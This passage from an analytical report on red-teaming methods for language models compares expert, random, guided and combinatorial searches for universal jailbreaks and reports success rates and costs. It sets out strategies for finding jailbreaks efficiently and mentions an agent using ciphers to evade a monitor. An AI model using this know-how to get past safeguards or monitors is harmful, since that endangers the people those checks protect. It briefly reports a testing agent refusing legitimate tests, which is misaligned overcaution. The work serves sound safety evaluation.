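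Heavy stacking is therefore a real handicap for an attacker using a weak model, but a small one for someone asking a strong model a single question. An attacker may also be able to avoid the handicap altogether. One jailbreak added machine-optimised text before the request without changing the question, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as evidence that the loss of accuracy disappears as models improve, which somewhat overstates its results. They don't check whether the answers they obtain are accurate.

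Jailbreaks reduced performance much more in a preliminary test of longer tasks. The Anthropic team gave a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and direct other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions. For the cipher attacks, the team wanted the agent to work entirely in cipher because a monitor would detect plain text, but the agent used cipher in only 28% to 77% of its turns. Its scores might have fallen further if it had always used cipher, though an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks might have reduced the drop.

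## The case for guided search

If a few combinations work well and most add little, the tester's main problem is finding those few. Suppose a tester has ten techniques and time for 1,000 tests. One technique succeeds in 30% of attempts and the other nine in 5%. Dividing the tests equally produces about 75 successes. If the tester tries each technique 20 times and then spends the remaining 800 on the one that did best, the total rises to about 255, assuming that is the 30% technique. With ten more weak techniques, an equal split would produce just over 60.

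Advocates of guided search conclude that choosing attacks well helps a tester more than having a larger selection. An expert's experience or software that records earlier results can guide the choice.

### One expert against a random draw

The best evidence for this view comes from FAR.AI's tests of July 2026. Timm and colleagues made two pools of variants from the same 67 components, which allow hundreds of millions of valid combinations. Software drew the 1,000 variants in the first pool at random. One experienced red-teamer wrote the 500 in the second pool by hand, often using components that had worked well before and leaving out those that seemed unlikely to help.

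Each of the 23 core strategies got a roughly equal share of both pools, about 43 random variants and 22 expert ones. The expert therefore couldn't base all 500 variants on the best core strategy, and could only choose what to add to each strategy, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The expert also didn't tailor the variants to any model. Both restrictions probably weakened the expert's pool.

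Most of the components came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so the team rewrote the components. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a person could find such material in about fifteen minutes with a web search. If the components are that easy to find, skill in combining them is scarcer than the components themselves.

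The objectives were 360 requests for dangerous help, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were for technical content with little innocent use, and half stated a plainly harmful aim. The team sent every prompt directly to a model, not through an application, so the results apply only to models and not to finished products.

### Three rounds of testing

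Running every variant on every objective would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used a funnel with three stages:

| Stage | Objectives per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | 72 | 54 (75%) |

Variants were scored separately for each domain and model, so one could advance for cyber requests on one model and drop out everywhere else. The second stage used objectives that hadn't appeared in the first, and the third used the domain's full set. A variant that passed all three stages was a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Since each kind of request makes up half of the 72, such a variant had to succeed on at least 18 of each.

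For four models, the first stage takes 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 tests, about a ninth of the full grid. Because the early stages have lower thresholds, a strong variant is unlikely to drop out through bad luck. If attempts are independent, a variant that succeeds on 75% of objectives has a 97% chance of passing the first stage. One that succeeds on 30% has a 19% chance of passing the first stage and a 3% chance of passing the second.

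This kind of screening is a simple form of guidance that helps even an attacker who picks variants at random. Under Timm and colleagues' assumptions, confirming that one variant is universal takes 103 tests. If the attacker first tries each variant on eight objectives, and only the one in ten that pass get the other 95 tests, the average falls to 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tests per variant. The team estimates that screening lowers the typical cost of finding a universal jailbreak in a domain from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5 and from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

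### What each pool found

The counts below include each variant once if it was universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Rate | Expert pool (500) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, based on the raw counts. The expert's pool was half the size of the random pool, so the advantage per variant is larger, at about 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak in the random pool would take about 16 tries on average for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 in the expert's pool.

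These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Many of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains, while those from the random pool mostly worked in one.

A good selection can go out of date when a developer changes a model. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5.

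### How much of the gap is skill

Only one person wrote the expert pool, so the experiment shows that one red-teamer did far better than a random draw, but not how well a typical red-teamer would do. Asking five people to write 100 variants each would have given some idea of how much results vary between red-teamers.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, draws on many more people by taking its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. In its November 2026 results, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. These per-attempt rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, but they do show that attacks chosen by people still sometimes work on newer models.

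The expert's 385 successes may also represent fewer than 385 distinct ideas. The expert kept reusing a small set of components, so those variants probably overlap more than the 63 from the random pool.

The random pool may also have been an especially weak baseline, because most of its variants probably had eight or more augmentations. Random variants limited to three or four might have done better, but Timm and colleagues don't report testing any. Part of the expert's advantage could therefore come from a simple habit, such as using few augmentations, that software could easily copy.

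Other parts of the expert's judgement may be just as easy to write down. The five components that the expert used far more often than the random draw all raised the success rate in the random pool. A tester without expertise could have found them by running the random pool, then used them to build a second one. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which introduces an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, describes the core techniques as mostly social engineering and pressure, with obfuscation adding marginal gains. A tester with little other knowledge could start from that rule of thumb.

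### Random search as a cheap gauge

The random pool found far fewer jailbreaks but pointed to the same weak domains. Timm and colleagues paired each of the two models that had universal jailbreaks with each of the five domains, then ranked the ten pairs by average attack success rate, once for each pool. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.93. The team concludes that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, and did not uncover different ones.

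A team without an expert can run a random sample, see which domains do worst and spend its remaining budget there. But the random success rate is a poor guide to how bad the problem is. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random variants were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's, so a developer who saw only the random result might think the model was nearly safe. Nor can the developer multiply the random rate by a fixed factor to get the expert's rate, because the expert's advantage was twice as large on one model as on the other.

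The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only ten pairs from two models. If one model is weaker than the other in most domains, that alone will make the two rankings similar. The calculation compares whole domains, so it can't show that the two pools exploited the same flaw within a domain. Because both pools used the same components, neither could reveal a weakness that only some other technique would expose.

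### Software that remembers what worked

An expert's time is limited, so researchers have tried to automate the choice of attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two AI agents. One reads recent papers, turns promising attacks into code and tries them on a small set of requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it before adding it to the library. The other agent chooses attacks from the library for each objective.

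The second agent uses a memory with three parts. One stores earlier objectives and the attacks chosen for them. Another tracks statistics for each attack, such as its success rate and the number of model calls it needs. The last lists what the agent has already tried on the current objective. The system also records which sequences of attacks have worked best.

Suppose the agent must get a customer's phone number from a shop's support assistant. It searches its memory for similar objectives and finds an earlier one, getting an e-mail address. If role play worked in 8 of 20 attempts and translation in 1 of 20, role play is the obvious choice. A third technique may have failed both times the agent tried it, but two failures are weak evidence, so it may be worth trying again. Zhou and colleagues designed the agent to balance proven combinations against rarely tried ones. A language model makes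 each choice and writes a reason for it.

Statistical rules can also make the choice, and in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) learned selection consistently did better than unguided selection.

Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 240 harmful requests and four models, all from 2024 or earlier. They compared it with other automated methods, and on one open model the results were:

| Method | Success rate | Model calls per objective | Calls spent on preparation |
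|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 |
| Self-taught strategies | 67% | 8 | 60,000 |
| Branching revisions | 60% | 762 | None listed |
| One line of revisions | 60% | 26 | None listed |

The success rates on the other models were less one-sided. The paper reports that AutoRedTeamer had higher success at lower cost on all four models, but it tied with the self-taught method on one and lost to it on another, by 69% to 76%. On the most resistant model, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests, while the other three adaptive methods managed 5% or less. A fixed template written by a human expert did better than those three, at 14%.

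These comparisons can't isolate the benefit of memory, because the methods also differ in the attacks available to them. Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether a larger library helps. The system succeeded on 75% of requests with only the four attacks that people had designed, 78% with only the eight that the first agent had added, and 82% with all twelve. Going from four attacks to twelve increases the number of ordered pairs from 12 to 132, but it raised the success rate by only seven percentage points, some of which could be chance.

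An agent that learns from past success may keep exploiting one reliable weakness and neglect others, as the tester with ten techniques did by using one of them in 800 tests. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may overfit to a particular model and produce narrow attacks that don't work elsewhere. Memory also helps least with the strongest targets. If every technique has always failed, the success rates are all zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one technique over another.

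### Dreadnode's agent

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that a toolset becomes harder to use well as its catalogue grows, because a tester can't remember the strengths and settings of hundreds of techniques. Their agent for Dreadnode's toolkit lets the tester describe a goal in ordinary English, then picks the techniques, writes and runs a script, and reports the results. If the attacks fail, the tester can ask for another approach without explaining the goal again.

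In the paper's only case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 objectives. It used three kinds of adaptive attack and five transform settings, including no transform. These make 15 pairs of attack and setting, out of the roughly 20,000 the catalogue allows. Trying every pair on every objective would have required 68 × 15 = 1,020 attacks. The agent ran 674 in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code.

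The reported attack success rate is 85%, which is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. But the paper labels only 401 of the attacks as jailbreaks, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Exactly 421 findings are rated medium or higher in severity, which matches the number of jailbreaks and partial successes combined. The other 152 are rated low and seem to be attacks that the target refused. Counting only full jailbreaks gives a rate of 59.5%.

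The study is also a poor test of the agent's choices, because the target was so easy to break that good choices were hard to tell from bad ones. Attacks without any transform scored 80% on the more generous measure, and one of the four transforms scored lower.

A single model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the team chose this model because models with stronger safety training refuse to help with some tests. Dheekonda told the publication that the agent itself sometimes refuses, because the model behind it mistakes a legitimate test for a harmful request. Such refusals could leave gaps in testing for the most dangerous categories.

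All three authors work for Dreadnode, and the agent requires access to the company's platform, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choices with an expert's, and they don't compare them with random choices either. A fair experiment would test the agent, an expert and random selection on the same target, with the same number of tries and the same judge. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at tasks such as long-term planning and social engineering that depends heavily on context.

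Dheekonda and colleagues cite broader evidence for automation. In a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, if participants chose when to automate, those who did may have been more skilled, or may have used automation mainly on challenges that suited it.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The target's replies can also guide the search, as they do in adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's tests used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive ones because searching against a live target is feasible for a few prompts but not for 1,500 variants and hundreds of objectives. They note that static attacks tend to stall against the most robust targets, where adaptive ones can be particularly effective. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from the kind of attack most likely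 to stall on such models.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the general case for adaptive testing, with adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

Two studies from June 2026 found a similar problem with defences against prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On one small open model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked strong in static tests let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

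In *AutoDojo* (2026), one defence reduced the success rate of static attacks to 0.0% on every model tested. Adaptive attacks regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped static ones. In a few cases, mainly against defences that were already weak, they did worse than static attacks. A tester who wants to know how vulnerable a product is should therefore run both kinds.

Adaptive attacks may do better partly because they get more attempts, so a fair comparison would give static attacks the same number.

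The extra tries also make adaptive testing expensive. Dreadnode's agent made 7,727 tries in its 674 attacks, or about 11 per attack. At that rate, the 240,000 tests in FAR.AI's first stage would have required about 2.75 million requests to the targets. The tester also pays for the model that writes each new attempt and the judge that scores each reply.

Adaptive tests are also harder to repeat. Each message depends on the previous reply, so a small random difference early in a conversation can change everything after it. A system with a memory varies further because its second run starts with the results of the first. Two models tested this way will usually receive different prompts, unlike models tested with a static set. A tester can save a successful adaptive prompt and resend it after a repair, but even if that prompt fails, a new search might find another that works.

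## What a finite test can say about a huge attack space

Nobody can run every variant, so every test result comes from a sample. How much a tester can infer about the untested variants depends on how they chose the sample and which meaning of "coverage" they use.

### What coverage can mean

Suppose the shop's support assistant reads text from three places: the chat window, support tickets and product reviews. The shop wants to prevent four harms: leaked customer data, unauthorised e-mails, offensive replies and false promises of refunds. One tester enters a request for a phone number in the chat window 60 times, each time with a different transform. Another tries an untransformed attack for each harm through each entry point.

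| What the tester counts | First tester (60 tests) | Second tester (12 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Single transforms | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Ordered pairs of transforms | 0 of 3,540 | 0 of 3,540 |
| Kinds of harm | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Entry points | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Both testers could truthfully report 100% coverage. If the shop filters chat messages but not reviews, the first tester will miss the weakness despite running five times as many tests as the second. If the filters stop every plain request but can't read Base64, the second tester will miss that weakness.

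OWASP tells testers to set minimum coverage criteria before they start, including which layers of the product they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. This keeps them from picking the most flattering measure afterwards. They should then report any category of threat they didn't test as a finding. The first tester's report would have to list tickets, reviews, three harms and every pair of transforms as untested.

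Some parts of an application are hard to reach by chatting with it. For products in which models act as agents, OWASP names four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and messages between agents. A tester can check the tools by sending forged requests directly to their access control. If the tester only goes through the model and it refuses every attack, the access control remains untested. To check retrieval, the tester plants text in a document, loads it by the normal route and confirms that a search returns it. Without that step, a pass may only mean that the attack never reached the model.

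Timm and colleagues covered some parts of the attack space well and others not at all. They used all 23 core strategies and tested five domains of harm. Their taxonomy also names five places where attack text can enter a model's input, including tool results, but they delivered each variant as a user message with optional follow-ups. A model that resisted every variant might still follow an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

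Researchers have proposed other measures. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measures how much of the space of unsafe tool use a set of tests reaches, for agents that cause harm while serving ordinary users. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that it differed between ordinary and jailbreak prompts, and used such internal signals to tell the two apart with about 94% accuracy. This is better evidence that the signals can detect jailbreaks than that they can measure how complete a set of tests is. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and storing them for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. *RACC* (2026) measures only internal features related to safety and counts, among other things, how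 many pairs of them occur together.

### Covering every pair without running every variant

Counting combinations is an old problem in software testing, because a program with many settings can fail only when two or three of them have particular values. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of *t* settings appears at least once. For example, a tester can switch role play, translation and a follow-up message on or off, which allows eight variants. Four tests are enough to cover every pair:

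| Test | Role play | Translation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. If an attack succeeds whenever role play and translation are both on, test 4 will reveal it. If the attack needs all three techniques, none of the tests will reveal it. The *t*-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all combinations of *t* settings that the set contains. These four tests have 100% 2-way coverage and 50% 3-way coverage.

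The savings grow quickly with the number of switches. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give a known formula for on/off switches. The minimum number of tests that covers every pair among *k* switches is the smallest *N* for which

*k* ≤ C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Seven tests can handle at most C(6, 4) = 15 switches, and eight can handle C(7, 4) = 35. The 21 augmentations in Timm and colleagues' toolset have 2,097,152 combinations, but eight tests cover every pair of their settings. Fourteen more augmentations would multiply the number of variants by 16,384 and require no extra tests.

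Longer lists raise the minimum. A single test can contain only one core strategy and one transform setting, so covering all pairs of the two takes at least 23 × 18 tests. In general, the minimum is at least the product of the *t* largest numbers of options, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. For 23 core strategies, 18 transform settings, 7 follow-up settings and 21 switches, this gives:

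| Combinations to cover | Calculation | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 23 × 18 | 414 |
| Triples | 23 × 18 × 7 | 2,898 |
| Fours | 23 × 18 × 7 × 2 | 5,796 |
| Every variant | 23 × 18 × 7 × 2^21 | 6,077,546,496 |

If every combination is allowed, 414 tests are also enough to cover all pairs of settings. The tester numbers the core strategies from 0 to 22 and the transform settings from 0 to 17, then writes one test for each pair of strategy and transform setting. The remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by seven determines the follow-up setting, so each strategy and each transform setting is tested with every follow-up setting. The tester can set the 21 switches by coin flips, with less than a 1% chance of leaving any pair uncovered.

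Real toolsets forbid some pairs of settings. Serra and colleagues note that this makes finding the smallest array NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is a modest obstacle in practice, because testers can use software that finds a good array, though not necessarily the smallest.

### How much a random draw covers

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random variants, or about 43.5 for each core strategy. If all 18 transform settings are equally likely, the chance that a given strategy is never paired with a given setting is (17/18)^43.5, or about 8%. The draw therefore covers about 92% of the 414 strategy-setting pairs and misses around 35.

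| Combination | Number possible | Share that 1,000 random variants cover |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and transform | 414 | 92% |
| Strategy, transform and one switch | 828 | 71% |
| Strategy, transform and follow-up | 2,898 | 29% |

Nearly all the other pairs appear, including every pair of switches. Overall, the random draw covers about 99% of the 3,557 pairs of settings. A report that gave only this figure would not show that almost all the missing pairs combine a strategy with a transform.

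A planned set of 1,000 tests could cover every pair more than twice, but at most 1,000 of the 2,898 triples of strategy, transform and follow-up, or 35%. Planning therefore improves coverage only slightly over a random draw of this size. It would help more with fewer tests, since 414 random variants would cover only about 64% of the strategy–transform pairs. It would also help more if the random draw were uneven. For example, if half of the 1,000 variants had no transform, coverage of the pairs that include one would fall to about 73%.

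### Whether failures depend on a few settings

Covering arrays save work because they rely on failures depending on only a few settings. There is good evidence for this in conventional software. According to Qin and colleagues, analyses of fault reports found that 2-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and 3-way testing about 90%, and a similar study found that 6-way testing could detect nearly all of them. Even for conventional software, Kuhn and Kacker warn that 2-way testing is not enough when the software is mission-critical.

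Language models may be different. In the earlier example of the shop with two filters, the attack needed one technique for each filter, so pairwise testing would have included it. If a third filter needs its own technique, only 3-way coverage guarantees a test that gets past all three. Attackers who combine many techniques may be using combinations too large for any practical array to cover.

A bigger problem is that some settings spoil an attack. Suppose a core strategy works with a certain persona, but six other augmentations each make the prompt too confusing. The attack then depends on eight settings, because it needs the strategy, the persona on, and the other six off. The smallest pairwise arrays tend to turn each augmentation on in about half the tests, so each test has around ten on. Such an array would have 100% pairwise coverage and so would include the strategy with the persona,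 but probably only in prompts that at least one of the six had spoiled. On average, only one in 64 of those prompts would have all six off.

A tester could reduce this problem by limiting each variant to three or four augmentations, but would then need more tests. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used covering arrays to choose simulated driving scenarios. They recommend adding random tests as another precaution, because a failure may depend on a combination of more settings than the array covers.

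*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers' results under a few input changes, such as blurring an image and changing its brightness, predict their results under more. If three changes act independently and individually leave a model with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy, all three together should leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Real changes often interact, so the team trained a second model on results with one or two changes to predict results with three or four. Its estimates of average accuracy were off by less than 7%, and using it avoided 60% to 80% of the test runs.

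This is encouraging, but four of the five tasks involved images and the fifth was text classification. An average can also be accurate even when the prediction misses the result a red-teamer most wants to find. If one combination in 1,000 is a very strong jailbreak, failing to predict it will hardly change the average.

### Repetition and order

In a covering array, a combination counts as tested once it has appeared in a single test. That works for a program that fails every time on the same input, but a language model may comply with the same attack only occasionally. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Running every strategy–transform pair that many times would take 414 × 59 = 24,426 tests. Testing each variant with several objectives provides some of that repetition, though a variant may work for only some objectives.

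Covering arrays also ignore order, which matters in toolsets that chain transforms. For three kinds of change with six levels each, including "none", Arif and colleagues count 216 combinations if order is ignored and 916 if order matters.

Sequence covering arrays are meant for cases where order may matter. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used one to reorder the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six are enough to put any three answers in every relative order. For some questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a different answer to at least half of the reordered versions. The model is old, but the result shows why a tester shouldn't assume that order has no effect.

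The savings are smaller for chains of transforms. Every version of a multiple-choice question contains all four answers, but a chain of two transforms contains only one ordered pair, so covering every ordered pair of PyRIT's 63 text converters takes 3,906 chains. A chain of three contains three ordered pairs, so covering them all would take at least 1,302 chains of that length. However, a third step that garbles the prompt would hide whatever the other two achieved.

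### Planned, random and guided tests on language models

Researchers have used pairwise testing on language models since at least 2023, when Garn and colleagues published *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*. No published trial seems to have compared a covering array, a random draw and an expert's choice on a jailbreak toolset. The closest study is *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), which does not include an expert's choice.

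The team, partly from BMW, described each test by features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors, and a language model turned the features into a prompt. A planned method chose combinations with 4-way coverage in mind, and a random method drew them blindly. A guided method started with random tests, kept those that came closest to causing a failure, then swapped and altered their features. Each method had two hours per run and six runs per model. The table gives averages across the models tested:

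| System | Failures: planned | Failures: random | Failures: guided | Types: planned | Types: random | Types: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 83 | 77 | 207 | 61% | 65% | 50% |
| Navigation, open source | 48 | 50 | 136 | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Navigation, BMW | 122 | 125 | 196 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Car controls, open source | 57 | 25 | 90 | 28% | 54% | 47% |

The "types" columns show how many groups of similar failures each method found. On a fifth system, BMW's prototype for car controls, planned tests found 138 failures and random tests found 144. Guided search was clearly better on only one of three models.

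Planning therefore made little difference to the number of failures found, except on the open-source car controls, where it found more than twice as many as random testing but of far fewer types. Guided search usually found the most failures but tended to concentrate on fewer types. The team reduced this concentration by rewarding tests that differed from earlier failures, but the search then found fewer failures overall. An earlier study, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), also found random and 4-way testing largely comparable on safety questions.

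The comparison of types uses equal-sized samples of failures, so guided search may still have reached more types in total because it had more failures. The judge also made a fair number of mistakes on safety questions, so a gap as small as 83 to 77 means little.

These results don't settle the question for jailbreak toolsets. A spelling error or a polite tone changes a prompt much less than a persona or a cipher does, so the trial may have had fewer strong interactions for a planned method to find. The 4-way method also didn't have to reach full coverage, so the trial is better evidence about planned sampling in general than about complete covering arrays.

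A tester can also choose each new test to be as different as possible from the earlier ones, without listing combinations. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) reports that this method found more failures on a limited budget across 46 prompt templates.

### What no successes in 1,000 tests means

Random sampling has an advantage that planned and expert selection lack, which is that it allows a statement about the variants nobody ran. Let *q* be the share of all variants that would succeed. Each random variant fails with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that *n* independent draws all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To find the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with no successes, set this chance to 5% and solve for *q*:

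(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of variants would succeed.

In a space of 10^8 variants, 0.3% is 300,000, so a model that resisted the whole sample could still have that many working jailbreaks. The percentage doesn't depend on the size of the space, so the same 1,000 failed attacks would allow for about 18 million successful ones among 6.1 billion variants. Lowering the limit to 3,000 in 10^8 would take 100,000 draws. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and OWASP warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because they seldom appear in tests.

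The limit is much weaker for any single part of the space. The test included about 43 random variants of each core strategy, and even if all of them failed, up to about 7% of that strategy's possible variants could still succeed.

The rule also assumes that the test recognises successes. Timm and colleagues checked their automated evaluators against human labels and found that they missed 24% of true jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the evaluators missed successes at the overall rate for every variant, a variant that worked on 90% of objectives would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, even a variant that worked on every objective would score only 67%. Missed successes could be part of the reason why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology, but they can't be the whole reason, because Grok 4.3 had ten. They are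 less likely to explain why the strongest models had none, because reviewers found no missed successes in a random check of 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Why the limit doesn't apply to an expert

The 0.3% figure applies only to variants drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose a jailbreak needs one particular core strategy, one particular transform setting, and the right position for eight of the switches. A random variant has a 1 in 105,984 (23 × 18 × 2^8) chance of meeting those conditions. A sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of including such a variant, and a tester would need about 318,000 draws for a 95% chance. A red-teamer who knows the recipe, or guesses most of it from experience, can write one on the first attempt. This is a realistic concern, since the expert's results on Gemini 3.1 Pro were far above the random ones.

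The rule also doesn't apply to the expert's own 500 variants, because they weren't a random sample. Another expert might combine the same components quite differently. All 500 failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't justify quoting 3/500, or 0.6%. Quoting 3/1,500 for the two pools combined would be wrong for the same reason. The expert's failures are still useful evidence, probably more useful than the random ones, but nobody can turn them into a percentage of the attack space.

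If a covering array includes every pair of settings and no test succeeds, the tester can rule out any pair that would reliably cause success whatever the other settings were. The tester can't put an upper limit on the share of all variants that would succeed unless the tests also contain a random element. The 414-test array described earlier contains one, because coin flips set its switches.

### From a share of variants to a cost of $14,200

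Timm and colleagues turn the rule of three into a price. They estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak roughly as:

cost per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one works

The team also multiplies the result by the redundancy factor described earlier. The number of variants tried is the size of the pool divided by the expected number of successes in it. If nothing in the pool succeeds, this would mean dividing by zero, so they replace the zero with −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, the largest expected number of successes that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none. For a pool of 1,000, the attacker would have to try about 334 variants on average.

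The resulting minimum is $14,200 for every model and domain in which the team found no universal jailbreak, including all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These models have different prices, so the figure looks like a common cut-off rather than a separate estimate for each one.

The team describes this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The calculation supports a weaker claim, because it sets a minimum only for the average cost, and individual attackers could spend far less or far more. If 0.3% of variants worked, one attacker in ten would find a working one within 35 tries, at about a tenth of the average cost.

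The minimum is also the same whether or not the attacker screens variants on eight objectives before running all 103 tests. By the team's own formula, screening should make failures much cheaper. If running all 103 tests on every variant costs $14,200, an attacker who rejected nearly all the variants after eight tests would pay about 8/103 of that, or $1,100. The minimum may therefore be much too high for an attacker who screens.

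The price also applies only to an attacker who searches at random with the team's software. Someone without the software would have to build it first, while an expert or an adaptive attack might find a jailbreak for less. The figure is a reasonable way to compare how well models resist one kind of search, but a company shouldn't treat it as the price of breaking its product.

### An experiment on equal budgets

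A fair trial could use Timm and colleagues' 67 components to compare three sets of 414 variants, chosen by a pairwise covering array, a random draw and an expert. At that size, the array would include every allowed strategy–transform pair and the random draw about 64% of them, so any benefit from planning should be easier to see than with 1,000 variants. All three sets would need the same validity rules, objectives, judge and number of requests. The expert would write their variants before seeing any replies, and the judge wouldn't be told which method had produced a prompt.

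The comparison needs several pools of each kind, because one expert may be unusually good or one random draw unusually lucky. Five experts, five random draws and five different arrays would give 15 pools. Running all 414 variants in each pool on 40 objectives would take 15 × 414 × 40 = 248,400 tests on one model, slightly more than the 240,000 that Timm and colleagues' first stage required for four models. If planning made no difference, the chance of all five arrays beating all five random draws would be one in 252.

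The target should be a model that some variants break and most don't, since the methods can't be compared if every attack fails. The researchers would decide before the test what counts as better. A sensible main measure is the number of objectives achieved at least once, and a second is the number of universal jailbreaks, discounted for near-copies.

Five more random pools, limited to three augmentations per variant, would bring the total to 331,200 tests and help explain the result. If those pools came close to the experts', much of the experts' advantage would come from keeping prompts simple. A large remaining gap would mean that the experts contribute something that neither coverage nor simplicity can replace. The trial would then have to be repeated on a second model, because combinations that work on one model often fail on another.

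## How toolsets are compared with one another

A company choosing a toolset will usually find how many attacks each tool contains and what share of them succeeded in a test. Neither figure is a reliable way to rank the tools, because developers count different things and a success rate also depends on the test's objectives, number of attempts and judge.

### What the advertised numbers count

Published totals for garak use different units. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe, usually with one to five probes each. Cankurt (2026) reports more than 120 "probe modules", while John-Mathews and Combessie (2026), in *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, list more than 120 "vulnerability categories". At one to five probes each, 33 categories would hold between 33 and 165 probes, so 120 is probably the number of individual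 probes. Some of these probes are very similar, such as four in one category that differ in the grammatical tense of the request.

A tester can run many garak probes as they are. A PyRIT converter needs an objective and a judge before it can test anything, and a taxonomy entry may be only a description.

| Toolset or catalogue | Date or version | Unit | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | December 2025 | Probe categories | 33 | *Uncovering Competency Gaps* |
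| garak | June 2026 | "Vulnerability categories", probably probes | 120+ | John-Mathews and Combessie |
| PyRIT | January 2026 | Apparently attack methods | 9 | *OpenRT* |
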